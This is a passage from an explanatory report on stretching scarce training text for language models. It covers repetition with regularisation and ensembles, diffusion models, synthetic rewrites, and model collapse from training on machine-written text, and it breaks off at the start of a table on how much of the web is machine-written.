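| Method | Limit of the loss | Saving in text at that limit | Saving with the largest models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (best run) | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The team measured 3.75 with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. These savings are in addition to those from ordinary repetition, because the standard method in the comparison also used its best number of passes over the data.

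Ensembles take a lot of compute to train. If each of the five models read the text 16 times, as the team's settings suggest, training them took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model that reads 200 million tokens once. Running the ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues could avoid most of that. They had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text together, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

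They also applied these ideas to Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. After further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, an ensemble of eight copies scored 40.6% on three sets of maths problems, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team calls this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but much of it came from better settings. The copy trained on 73 billion tokens used the original developers' settings. With 4 billion tokens, changing only the batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model) raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Stronger weight decay didn't help here.

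Lovelace and colleagues confirmed that strong weight decay is useful when training from scratch. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. But strong weight decay made models that read their text only once worse at every compute budget. With 250 million tokens, it became worthwhile at about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, well over 100 times what a compute-optimal model would use for that much text.

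Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with another form of regularisation. Their models also train on a copy of each passage with some of the tokens hidden at random. In the example above, the name of the café would sometimes be missing, so the model couldn't rely on it. They tested this on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 million to 400 million tokens. For the three larger amounts of text, they estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much data. Larger models gained more, as you would expect if the gain comes from less memorisation.

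The improvement on practical tests is less convincing. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model's score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing alone would get 50%.

### Do diffusion models learn more from repetition?

Most language models predict text from left to right, but a diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks. It writes by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The blanks are in different places each time the model trains on the passage, so even one sentence provides many different exercises.

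Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens. After one pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model was far worse, with a loss of 10.65 against the ordinary model's 7.07. But the best ordinary model stopped improving after about 50 passes, at a loss of 3.71, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. The constant R\* was about 500 for diffusion models, so a hundred passes would be worth about 90 times the original text by the formula.

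To find out why, they trained ordinary models to predict the same text in several different orders. With 16 orders, an ordinary model came close to the diffusion models, which suggests that the variety of prediction tasks explains much of the advantage. According to Xu and colleagues, a separate team led by Ni also reported in 2025 that diffusion models do better on repeated text.

Xu and colleagues argue that these comparisons were unfair to ordinary models, because both kinds used a weight decay of 0.1. Prabhudesai and colleagues had taken their settings from Muennighoff's work on ordinary models and thought this might slightly favour those models. But for repeated text, a weight decay of 0.1 is far too low. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

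| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's advantage. The ordinary model's small lead in the second row doesn't show that it is better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. The results were similar at two other sizes. So random blanks reduce memorisation, but developers can get most of that benefit by changing one setting of an ordinary model.

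Even without this criticism, diffusion wouldn't help the largest developers soon. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion models overtake ordinary ones grows as the 2.17 power of the amount of unique text. Extrapolated to 100 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 5×10³² FLOP, or 10,000 times the training run that Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028. This estimate is very rough because the formula is based on at most 100 million tokens, but strong weight decay would clearly take less compute to try.

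### Adding parameters while the text stays fixed

The other option is undertraining, which means spending extra compute on a larger model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues applied the Chinchilla formula to a fixed training set of 300 trillion tokens and estimated that this is worth at most about 100 times more compute.

A simplified version of that calculation, with both exponents equal to a third, shows why the gains reach a plateau. At the compute-optimal point, the size term and the text term are then equal. Call each of them t, so that the part of the loss above E is 2t. Multiplying the parameters by k shrinks the size term to t/k^(1/3) and leaves the text term alone:

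Loss above E = t × (1 + 1/k^(1/3))

However large k becomes, this can't fall below t, which is half the starting value. With unlimited text, halving the loss above E takes 64 times the compute, so the plateau is worth 64 times the compute, close to the 100 that Villalobos and colleagues found. The same reasoning gives the value of each step on the way:

| Parameters and compute multiplied by | Worth as much as this increase in compute with unlimited text |
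|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 times |
| 100 | 20 times |
| 1,000 | 36 times |
| No limit | 64 times |

The first tenfold increase is a fairly good use of compute, but the next two are not. A larger model also takes more computation to use. With a thousand times the parameters, each answer would take a thousand times the computation. If there had been more text, 36 times the training compute would have produced the same improvement.

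The experiments with small models suggest that this calculation is too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another. It assumes that a larger model is never worse, but Kim and colleagues found that larger models did get worse until they raised weight decay. Because the 300 trillion tokens already include about three passes over the same text, larger models would also have more opportunity to memorise it. But ensembles did better than the best single model of any size. The loss at which models plateau therefore depends on the training method as well as the amount of text, and better methods can lower it.

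### Would these gains hold for the largest models?

When training models from scratch, Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 800 million in their main experiments on repetition, and Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, about 20,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used.

Some evidence suggests the gains will last. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and ensembles with strong weight decay kept an advantage of about fivefold at every size. As the amount of text grows, the fitted curves for their methods also fall at almost the same rate as one another, as they would if the saving were constant. Weight decay and ensembles are also old techniques that worked on images and small collections of text long before anyone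 trained a large language model.

But an eightfold range of text is a weak basis for a 20,000-fold extrapolation, and formulas that give similar losses for small training sets can give very different losses for large ones. In Kim's fits, loss levels off at about 1.9 as the amount of text grows. The curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to large, strongly regularised models is only about a tenth lower than Kim's at 200 million tokens, but at 100 trillion tokens it gives a loss of about 0.8, less than half of Kim's minimum.

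Lovelace's two formulas have the same problem. For a model with 5 trillion parameters that reads 100 trillion tokens four times, the simple version gives an overfitting penalty of 0.003, which is small. The detailed version gives 0.27, which would make the repetition disastrous. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of leading models.

Leading models also have far fewer parameters relative to the amount of text they read. Kim's largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about one for every twenty tokens. It therefore has much less room to memorise its training set, and strong weight decay might well reduce its performance. These methods become useful when developers have far more compute than the available text requires. Leading developers would reach that point only if they ran out of new text and kept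 adding compute for years.

Kim's full method would become feasible even later. Training a compute-optimal model on 100 trillion tokens takes about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, and the full method would take 10,000 times that, or 3×10³¹. If training compute reaches 5×10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could do such a run in about 2032. Versions that use less compute would be possible earlier, but they would save less text.

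If the fivefold saving did hold at that scale, it would offset less than two years of growth in training sets at the historical rate. Leading models use tens of thousands of times more language than a person does, so the saving would still leave them using thousands of times more. These methods help when text is scarce, but no amount of rereading can teach a model a skill that the text doesn't show.

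The savings are most useful today where text is already scarce. After filtering, the web collection that Muennighoff and colleagues examined had only about 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, roughly the amount used in these experiments. A developer working in one of those languages, or adding a specialist subject to an existing model as Kim's team did with mathematics, doesn't have to extrapolate far from the experiments' results.

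## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

When human text runs short, a developer can also train on text that another model wrote. Experiments since 2024 show that models often learn more from rewritten human documents than from repeated training on the originals, and some large developers already train on such rewrites. But the best results come from methods that start with human documents and usually keep the originals in the training set. Developers therefore still need human writing, although this kind of synthetic text makes the supply go further.

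### Rewriting, prompted generation and distillation

In rewriting, a model restates a human-written document in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the document, so the rewriting model can be small.

In prompted generation, a model receives only a topic or short instruction and writes from what it learned in training. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. Cosmopedia's second version has about 27 billion tokens, which is small compared with the web because the method needs a large and expensive model.

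Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. Raphael's hypothesis about DeepSeek involved distillation. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the smaller model improves quickly and then levels off near its teacher's performance. That is useful to a company that wants a cheap model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill.

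These practices overlap because a model rewriting a document can add information it learned elsewhere, in which case the rewriting is partly distillation.

### From a web page to training text

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how NVIDIA turned Common Crawl's English pages into a training set. Suppose one page, invented here, contains this text:

> Home > Blog > Bread. my sourdough starter nearly died last wk lol. had it on the windowsill at abt 8C and it just sat there, moved it next to the boiler (25ish) and it doubled in 5 hrs!! Subscribe to our newsletter

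1. A program extracts the text from the page's code. Other programs discard pages that aren't in English and remove near-duplicates.
2. Three automatic graders score the page, and the highest score counts. NVIDIA sorted pages into 20 groups by score, tested how much each group helped a partly trained model, and merged them into five quality levels. This page lands in the lowest level, which holds 9% of the tokens.
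3. The program cuts long pages into segments, because the rewriter tends to leave out details when it gets too much text at once.
4. The rewriter, a model with 12 billion parameters, restates the segment in the style of Wikipedia: "Here is a paraphrased version: A sourdough starter kept at about 8 °C showed no growth. After its owner moved it to a place at about 25 °C, it doubled in volume in five hours."
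5. A last program deletes the opening phrase and throws away unfinished outputs and any shorter than 50 tokens, so a real passage would have to be longer than this one.

If the graders had put the page in the top level, the rewriter would have produced four more versions: questions with answers, a condensed passage, a text with only the useful knowledge, and a list of facts. Rewriting 451 billion tokens of top-level pages this way produced about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens. NVIDIA didn't rewrite the middle levels, which held 78% of the tokens. The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion human-written tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones, so it is 30% synthetic.

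The rewriter could also have written "Sourdough starters double in five hours at 25 °C", which turns one baker's experience into a general rule. Su and colleagues didn't check the rewrites for such errors. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) found that when a model with about a billion parameters turned documents into questions and other new formats, only 35% of the results were faithful to the source. Reinforcement learning that rewarded faithfulness raised this to 96%, as measured by the same automatic judge that had provided the reward.

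### Rewriting when human text is plentiful

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) combined 85 billion tokens of human text from C4 with an equal amount of model-rewritten text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding after training on the mixture, compared with 47.4% after training on the human half alone. Doubling the human text to 170 billion tokens didn't help (47.3%).

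About 40% of the two-point gain came from one test, TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter corrected misconceptions as it rephrased the pages. If so, that part of the gain was distillation of the rewriter's own knowledge.

Su and colleagues ran two comparisons with models of 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. In the first, the training set repeated the best pages eight times, and replacing four of those repetitions with synthetic versions raised the average score on ten tests from 55.8 to 56.7. In the second, rewriting the worst pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1, possibly because the rewriting introduced errors.

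*BeyondWeb*, a paper from DatologyAI, reports much larger gains. The company sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7% on 14 tests when trained on 40% synthetic text and 60% ordinary web text, compared with 56.6% with web text alone and 61.1% when the synthetic part came from NVIDIA's collection. Some of the seven-point gain over web text alone must come from selection, because DatologyAI rewrote carefully chosen pages and compared the result with a barely filtered collection.

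A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* comes closer to the question of a shortage. Models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different human tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| Human text and *BeyondWeb*'s rewrites | 50.4% |

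On these figures, synthetic text did better than new human text. But Llama 3.1, the model that wrote the continuations, had trained on 15 trillion tokens, 750 times as many as the models in the table. A developer with only 10 billion tokens couldn't have built it.

Rewriting also takes compute that a developer could spend on more training. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 GPU-hours to generate their 85 billion tokens, several times what it took to train one of their models. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) compares these two uses of compute. A model trained partly on rewrites of poor web pages did better in all five groups of tests than a model trained with the same total compute on about four passes over the best 28.8 billion human tokens.

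### Rewriting when human text is scarce

Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, tested what a model could gain without help from a stronger one. They searched a collection of web pages for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They then took a model already trained on that collection and trained it to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model then wrote new documents, using the whole collection as starting material.

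In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters had 10 billion tokens of human text and enough compute to train on 200 billion tokens. In the version that added synthetic text, 37.5% of the training tokens were synthetic, and the model trained on the human text 12.5 times. In a larger version, with 50 billion human tokens and enough compute for a trillion, the synthetic share was 12.5%.

Yu and Xiong studied even smaller collections, each a tenth of what a compute-optimal model would need. They added rewrites of every document to the originals, and whenever the model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter to concentrate on what the model hadn't yet learned. The table compares average scores on each team's own set of tests:

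| Experiment | Human tokens | Repeating the human text | Adding synthetic text | Using far more human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Yu and Xiong | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| Yu and Xiong | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Yu and Xiong | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

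In Yang's experiments, synthetic text gave a little under half the benefit of having 10 to 20 times as much human text. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, synthetic text was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as much human text as repetition was, and in the last two rows of the table it beat fresh human text.

That last result depends on which tests are used. In the largest experiment, synthetic text gave better results on six of the nine, mostly questions about science and common sense. Fresh human text gave better results on the other three, including HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Many of the rewrites were questions with answers, so they were good practice for most of the tests. Yu and Xiong's rewriter had also been trained on far more text than the models that learned from its rewrites.

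Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of that outside help in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They started with 5 billion human tokens and trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters. For each model, the human text was rewritten by a model of the same size that had been trained on the same 5 billion tokens once. The rewriting model's only other training was on 7 million tokens of example rewrites by a stronger model. At every size, training on the best mixture of human text and rewrites produced a better model than training on human text alone, even when training on the human text stopped before repetition did any harm. The best mixture contained more rewrites as compute increased. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites tested rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text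 to 71% with enough for 24.

### Can a model add information it doesn't have?

Strictly speaking, text written by models can't replace text written by people. When a model rewrites a human document, the result depends on the document, the model's parameters and random choices among likely tokens. The random choices carry no information about the world, so apart from lucky guesses, everything true in the rewrite follows from the document or from something the model had already learned.

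But a model doesn't learn everything a document contains by training on it once. Yang and colleagues point to the well-known problem that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to conclude that "B is A". From the sentence "Ada Lovelace's mother was Annabella Milbanke", a model may learn to name Lovelace's mother and still be unable to name Milbanke's daughter. A rewrite that states the fact in the other direction teaches the model something it would have missed, even though a human reader would learn nothing new from it.

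Rewriting can also supply kinds of text that are rare on the web. *BeyondWeb* estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational, though people mostly use language models by asking them questions. Rewriting can also spell out reasoning that a writer skipped. If a shop's page lists a £45 coat at £36 after a 20% discount, the rewriting model can add that 20% of 45 is 9 and that 45 minus 9 is 36.

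Rewording may help most with rare facts, because ten differently worded versions of a page are harder for a model to memorise word for word than the same page repeated ten times. When Yu and Xiong left out the new formats and kept only close paraphrases, their smallest model's average score on three tests of world knowledge fell from 59.8% to 56.0%.

Synthetic text doesn't add new facts about the world. If no page reports last week's election result, a rewrite could include it only by luck. A model could turn a finished spreadsheet into a tutorial, but it would have to guess what the analyst did first. Synthetic text therefore helps much more when there is too little text than when the existing text lacks the needed information.

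Guessing also introduces factual errors. In one of the human documents in Yang's collection, the writer complains that a San Diego café, Lestat, doesn't know how to make excellent espresso. A synthetic document based on it calls the same café "by far" a stand-out. An automatic check found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of the human documents. The synthetic text still helped, presumably because most of what a model learns from a document isn't its particular facts.

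### Why mixtures usually do better

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of human-written and model-written text. Training only on web pages that a model had rewritten was no faster than training on the original pages. Models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds original pages reached the same loss as models trained only on original pages, with 5 to 10 times less training. Textbooks that a model had written from prompts did worse than web pages when used alone, but a mixture with one third textbooks eventually overtook web pages. The human text in these comparisons was unfiltered, so a developer with well-filtered pages should expect smaller gains.

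One reason is that models clean up text too much when they rewrite it. Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites were bad at predicting text with typos, unusual symbols and leftover formatting, which often appear in real documents and in what users write. Kang and colleagues found that models were worse at predicting words that were common in the test text but rare in the training text, and that no single source of training text covered all of these words. Unusual text can also become rarer with each generation of models if each one trains on the previous one's output.

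Roberts and colleagues put this into a formula. In their scaling law, the part of the loss that more parameters and more text can't remove depends on R, the share of the training text that is synthetic. Slightly rearranged, it is:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ × ln[(1 − R) + ρₙR] − λₛ × ln[R + ρₛ(1 − R)]

The first bracket measures how much of the mixture shows patterns typical of human text, such as slang. Human text counts fully, but rewrites count only as a fraction ρₙ because they contain fewer of these patterns. The second bracket does the same for patterns typical of rewrites, such as neat answers to questions. The constants λₙ and λₛ measure how much each kind of pattern matters in the test.

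Suppose both λs are 0.05 and both ρs are 0.1. Human text alone or rewrites alone would then add 0.115 to the loss. An equal mixture would add only 0.060, because the logarithmic penalty is much larger when something is nearly absent than when it is moderately scarce. With other constants, the best mixture can be mostly human or entirely synthetic. In Roberts's main experiments, the best synthetic share for mathematics and code rose to 100%, because the rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the human collection contained.

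### Do the gains survive in larger models?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, think they mostly don't. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each synthetic token counts as a fraction η of a human one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × S)^β

S is the number of synthetic tokens. As S grows, η shrinks, so that η × S approaches a ceiling. Their constants make it possible to calculate that ceiling, here for models with 20 human tokens per parameter and as a multiple of the human text:

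| Parameters | Most that paraphrasing can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7 times | 8 times |
| 600 million | 0.7 times | 4 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.03 times | 1.5 times |

If this holds, paraphrasing is almost worthless for models of the size that companies sell.

Roberts and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with a 22-billion-parameter model. When rewrites made up 32% of its training text, its average loss over 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte (a measure that doesn't depend on how software splits the text into tokens), compared with 1.061 for an equally large model trained only on human text. The rewriter had only 1.7 billion parameters, so by the paper's way of counting, the rewriting took less than 2% of the compute. The model trained with rewrites also predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter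 did, which shows that a rewriter's ability isn't a firm limit on the model trained with its text.

The separate scores help reconcile the two papers. A third of the improvement came from computer code, and the rewriter had seen much more code than the human collection contained. On four collections of ordinary web pages, the effect of the rewrites ranged from a 0.4% higher loss to a 1.9% lower one. Qin and colleagues had measured loss on the same kind of text that their models trained on. It seems that rewriting does little to help a large model predict ordinary web text, but can still pass on skills that the human text lacks. This reading also fits the gains on question-answering tests in *BeyondWeb*, which were about as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

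Adding more synthetic text of one kind eventually stops helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studies mathematical text that a large model generated from web pages. Roberts and colleagues report that the gains levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

No published experiment tests any of this with tens of trillions of human tokens. If leading developers did get Yu and Xiong's 3.4- to 5.2-fold saving in human text, training sets growing at the historical rate would use up the stock 1.4 to 1.9 years later. On Qin's figures, there would be hardly any delay.

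### What developers say they use

Unusually, NVIDIA published both its training set and the rewriting instructions. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from that set. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, though better filtering accounts for some of the difference.

Other evidence is mostly second-hand. *BeyondWeb* says that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 all report substantial use of rewritten text or meaningful gains from it, but doesn't give the share of rewritten text in any model's training data. Kang and colleagues report that Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic textbooks. They say Microsoft credits synthetic text with improving the later models' reasoning but admits that it can leave them with weaker factual knowledge. They also say that Meta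 uses synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after main pretraining.

These statements show that developers now routinely train leading models on synthetic text, but not how much of the training data is synthetic. Market forecasts that synthetic data will make up most training data by a given year should therefore count as unproven unless the forecasters explain how they measured today's share. They should also say what they count as synthetic, since a paraphrased web page and a textbook written from a one-line prompt depend on human text to very different degrees.

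## Does training on machine-written text damage later models?

Developers produce some synthetic text on purpose and can check that it helps. They also collect machine-written text by accident, because about a quarter of web pages now contain some. If each generation of models trained only on the previous generation's output, their own output would become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. Experiments confirm this but also show that keeping the original text in the training set prevents most of the damage. Developers generally keep it, and no deployed model is known to have collapsed.

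### A bell curve refitted to its own output

The simplest example of model collapse involves no language at all. Suppose adults' heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 cm. Measure five people and fit a new bell curve to them by calculating their mean and standard deviation. Then discard the measurements, draw five new heights at random from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat. This table shows an invented run:

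| Generation | Five heights (cm) | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Share over 190 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | | 170 | 10 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 158, 166, 171, 177, 183 | 171 | 9.7 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 162, 166, 173, 177, 182 | 172 | 8.1 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 159, 167, 172, 175, 182 | 171 | 8.6 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 164, 168, 170, 174, 179 | 171 | 5.7 | 0.05% |

In generation 2, the heights differ from their mean by −10, −6, 1, 5 and 10. The squares of these differences add up to 262. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 65.5, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 8.1 cm. By generation 4, the share of people over 190 cm has fallen from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100. A sample of five from that curve will almost never include one, so they will probably be rare in the next curve too.

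Chance can also widen the spread, as it did in generation 3, and dividing by 4 instead of 5 makes the variance correct on average. The variance still tends to shrink over many generations because each one multiplies it by a random factor, and a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves only 75% of the original. A theorem in *Context Collapse* (2026) implies that with a fixed sample size, the variance shrinks towards zero with probability 1. The average over all runs stays the same only because a small and shrinking share of runs has enormous variance.

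With five heights per generation, the standard deviation typically falls by about 13% each time, to 2.6 cm after ten generations and 0.7 cm after twenty. With 1,000 heights per generation, the standard deviation would take about 1,400 generations to halve. The theorem also shows that the spread never reaches zero if the samples grow fast enough, such as by doubling every generation. Adding five people every generation is too slow.

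Rare words can disappear in a similar way. If a word makes up one in a million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that only counted words would give it a probability of zero, and the word could never come back. Language models give every token some probability, so they don't lose words this abruptly, but each generation can still use rare words less often than the last.

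### Nine generations of a language model

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on machine-written text using OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They further trained the pretrained model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the collection, and it generated the next 64, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection and continued for nine generations.

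The study measured perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m's perplexity on the Wikipedia articles was 115 before the extra training and 34 after it.

When later generations were trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, equivalent to a rise in loss from about 3.5 to between 4.0 and 4.1. The researchers found only minor degradation when each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data.

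The generated text also got much worse. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But even the models that had seen none of the original articles predicted real articles much better than OPT-125m had before its extra training.

The method of generating text probably made the damage worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, so it left out unusual wording from the start. The models' output was also very repetitive, but this doesn't seem to have caused the collapse, because perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repetition.

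### Replacing the old text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that earlier studies mostly assumed that new data replace old data. They compared replacing the old data with adding the new data to it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next generation of models.

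When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss rose over the generations at every model size, and by the eighth generation a model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, loss stayed the same or fell. The experiment contained no human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories that stood in for it.

Adding stories also gives later models more to train on, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers trained some models on equally large collections of only new synthetic stories. Loss still rose, though more slowly. It rose faster when they made the models choose more predictable words, which supports the suspicion that beam search worsened the collapse in the Wikipedia experiment.

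They explain the difference with linear regression, which estimates how an output depends on several inputs from noisy examples. Each fitted model produces a new batch of examples, with fresh noise. If each model trains only on the latest batch, the noise from every generation adds to the error, so after n generations the error is n times as large as the first model's. If the researchers keep every batch, it is:

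Error after n generations = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the estimate a tenth as far. The error is a squared distance, so this batch adds a hundredth of the first model's error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

If developers discard the old batches but make each new one as large as the whole pile would have been, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

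| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Adding new data while keeping the old limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, since the hundredth model still has 63% more error than the first. It also works less well for some kinds of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept all the old images, and details such as glasses disappeared.

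### Can a small share of machine-written data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in human data isn't enough. They show that even if only 1% of the training data are synthetic, a model can reach a point where more data no longer improve it. They also use linear regression, but they study a single model whose training set grows while the synthetic share, p, stays fixed. In the simplest case:

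Error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs, σ² is the amount of noise, and c² measures how far the pattern in the synthetic examples is from the true one. More examples shrink the first term but not the second.

Suppose d is 100 and both σ² and c² are 1. If 30% of the examples are synthetic, the second term is 0.09, and it becomes the larger one after only about 1,100 examples. If 1% are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term is larger until there are a million examples. The 1% result is therefore correct but less alarming than it seems, because the synthetic data hardly matter before then.

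The result assumes that synthetic data always contain the same amount of error, no matter how good the model that produced them is. If better models write more accurate text, c² falls and so does the limit. The result is therefore compatible with Gerstgrasser's, where training the first model on more data reduces the error in every later model.

The theory also assumes that synthetic data are a less accurate version of what human data already teach, so it rules out rewrites that improve a model by teaching it something extra.

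Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Models trained on a larger share of synthetic stories improved more slowly as the amount of text grew. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

### One real data point in every generation

A study published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 seems to suggest a remedy that needs very little data. An earlier version, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), shows that adding one new data point from outside each time the model is retrained can prevent collapse in some exponential families. Exponential families are a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss.

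For example, suppose you estimate a coin's chance of heads from some tosses, simulate new tosses with that chance, estimate it again from the simulated tosses, and keep repeating this. Sooner or later, all the simulated tosses in a round will be heads or all will be tails. The estimate will then be 100% or 0%, and it can never change. If every round also includes one toss of a real coin, that coin will eventually land the other way and the estimate can recover.

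But an estimate that can recover isn't necessarily accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for how a model's parameters vary in the long run. For a fair coin with m real tosses per round, and far more simulated ones, it implies that the probability density of the estimate p is proportional to:

[p(1 − p)]^(m−1)

With one real toss per round, the exponent is zero, so the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The model hasn't collapsed, but it is useless. With 100 real tosses per round, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the correct 50% in 95% of rounds. A very small amount of real data can prevent collapse, but an accurate estimate requires much more.

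King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The earlier version of the study makes the more cautious claim that the effect depends on the model and the data added. Jangjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the classical statistics in their theory.

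A model of a coin toss has to estimate only one number, but a language model has to learn millions of separate facts and phrases, so one new sentence about church towers wouldn't correct what it had lost about jackrabbits. King's College London says the team hopes to test the idea on neural networks next.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

In 2022, Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The measured share is much lower. The most thorough estimate, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Other estimates appear in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026),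 and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), which reports figures from the marketing firm Graphite.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
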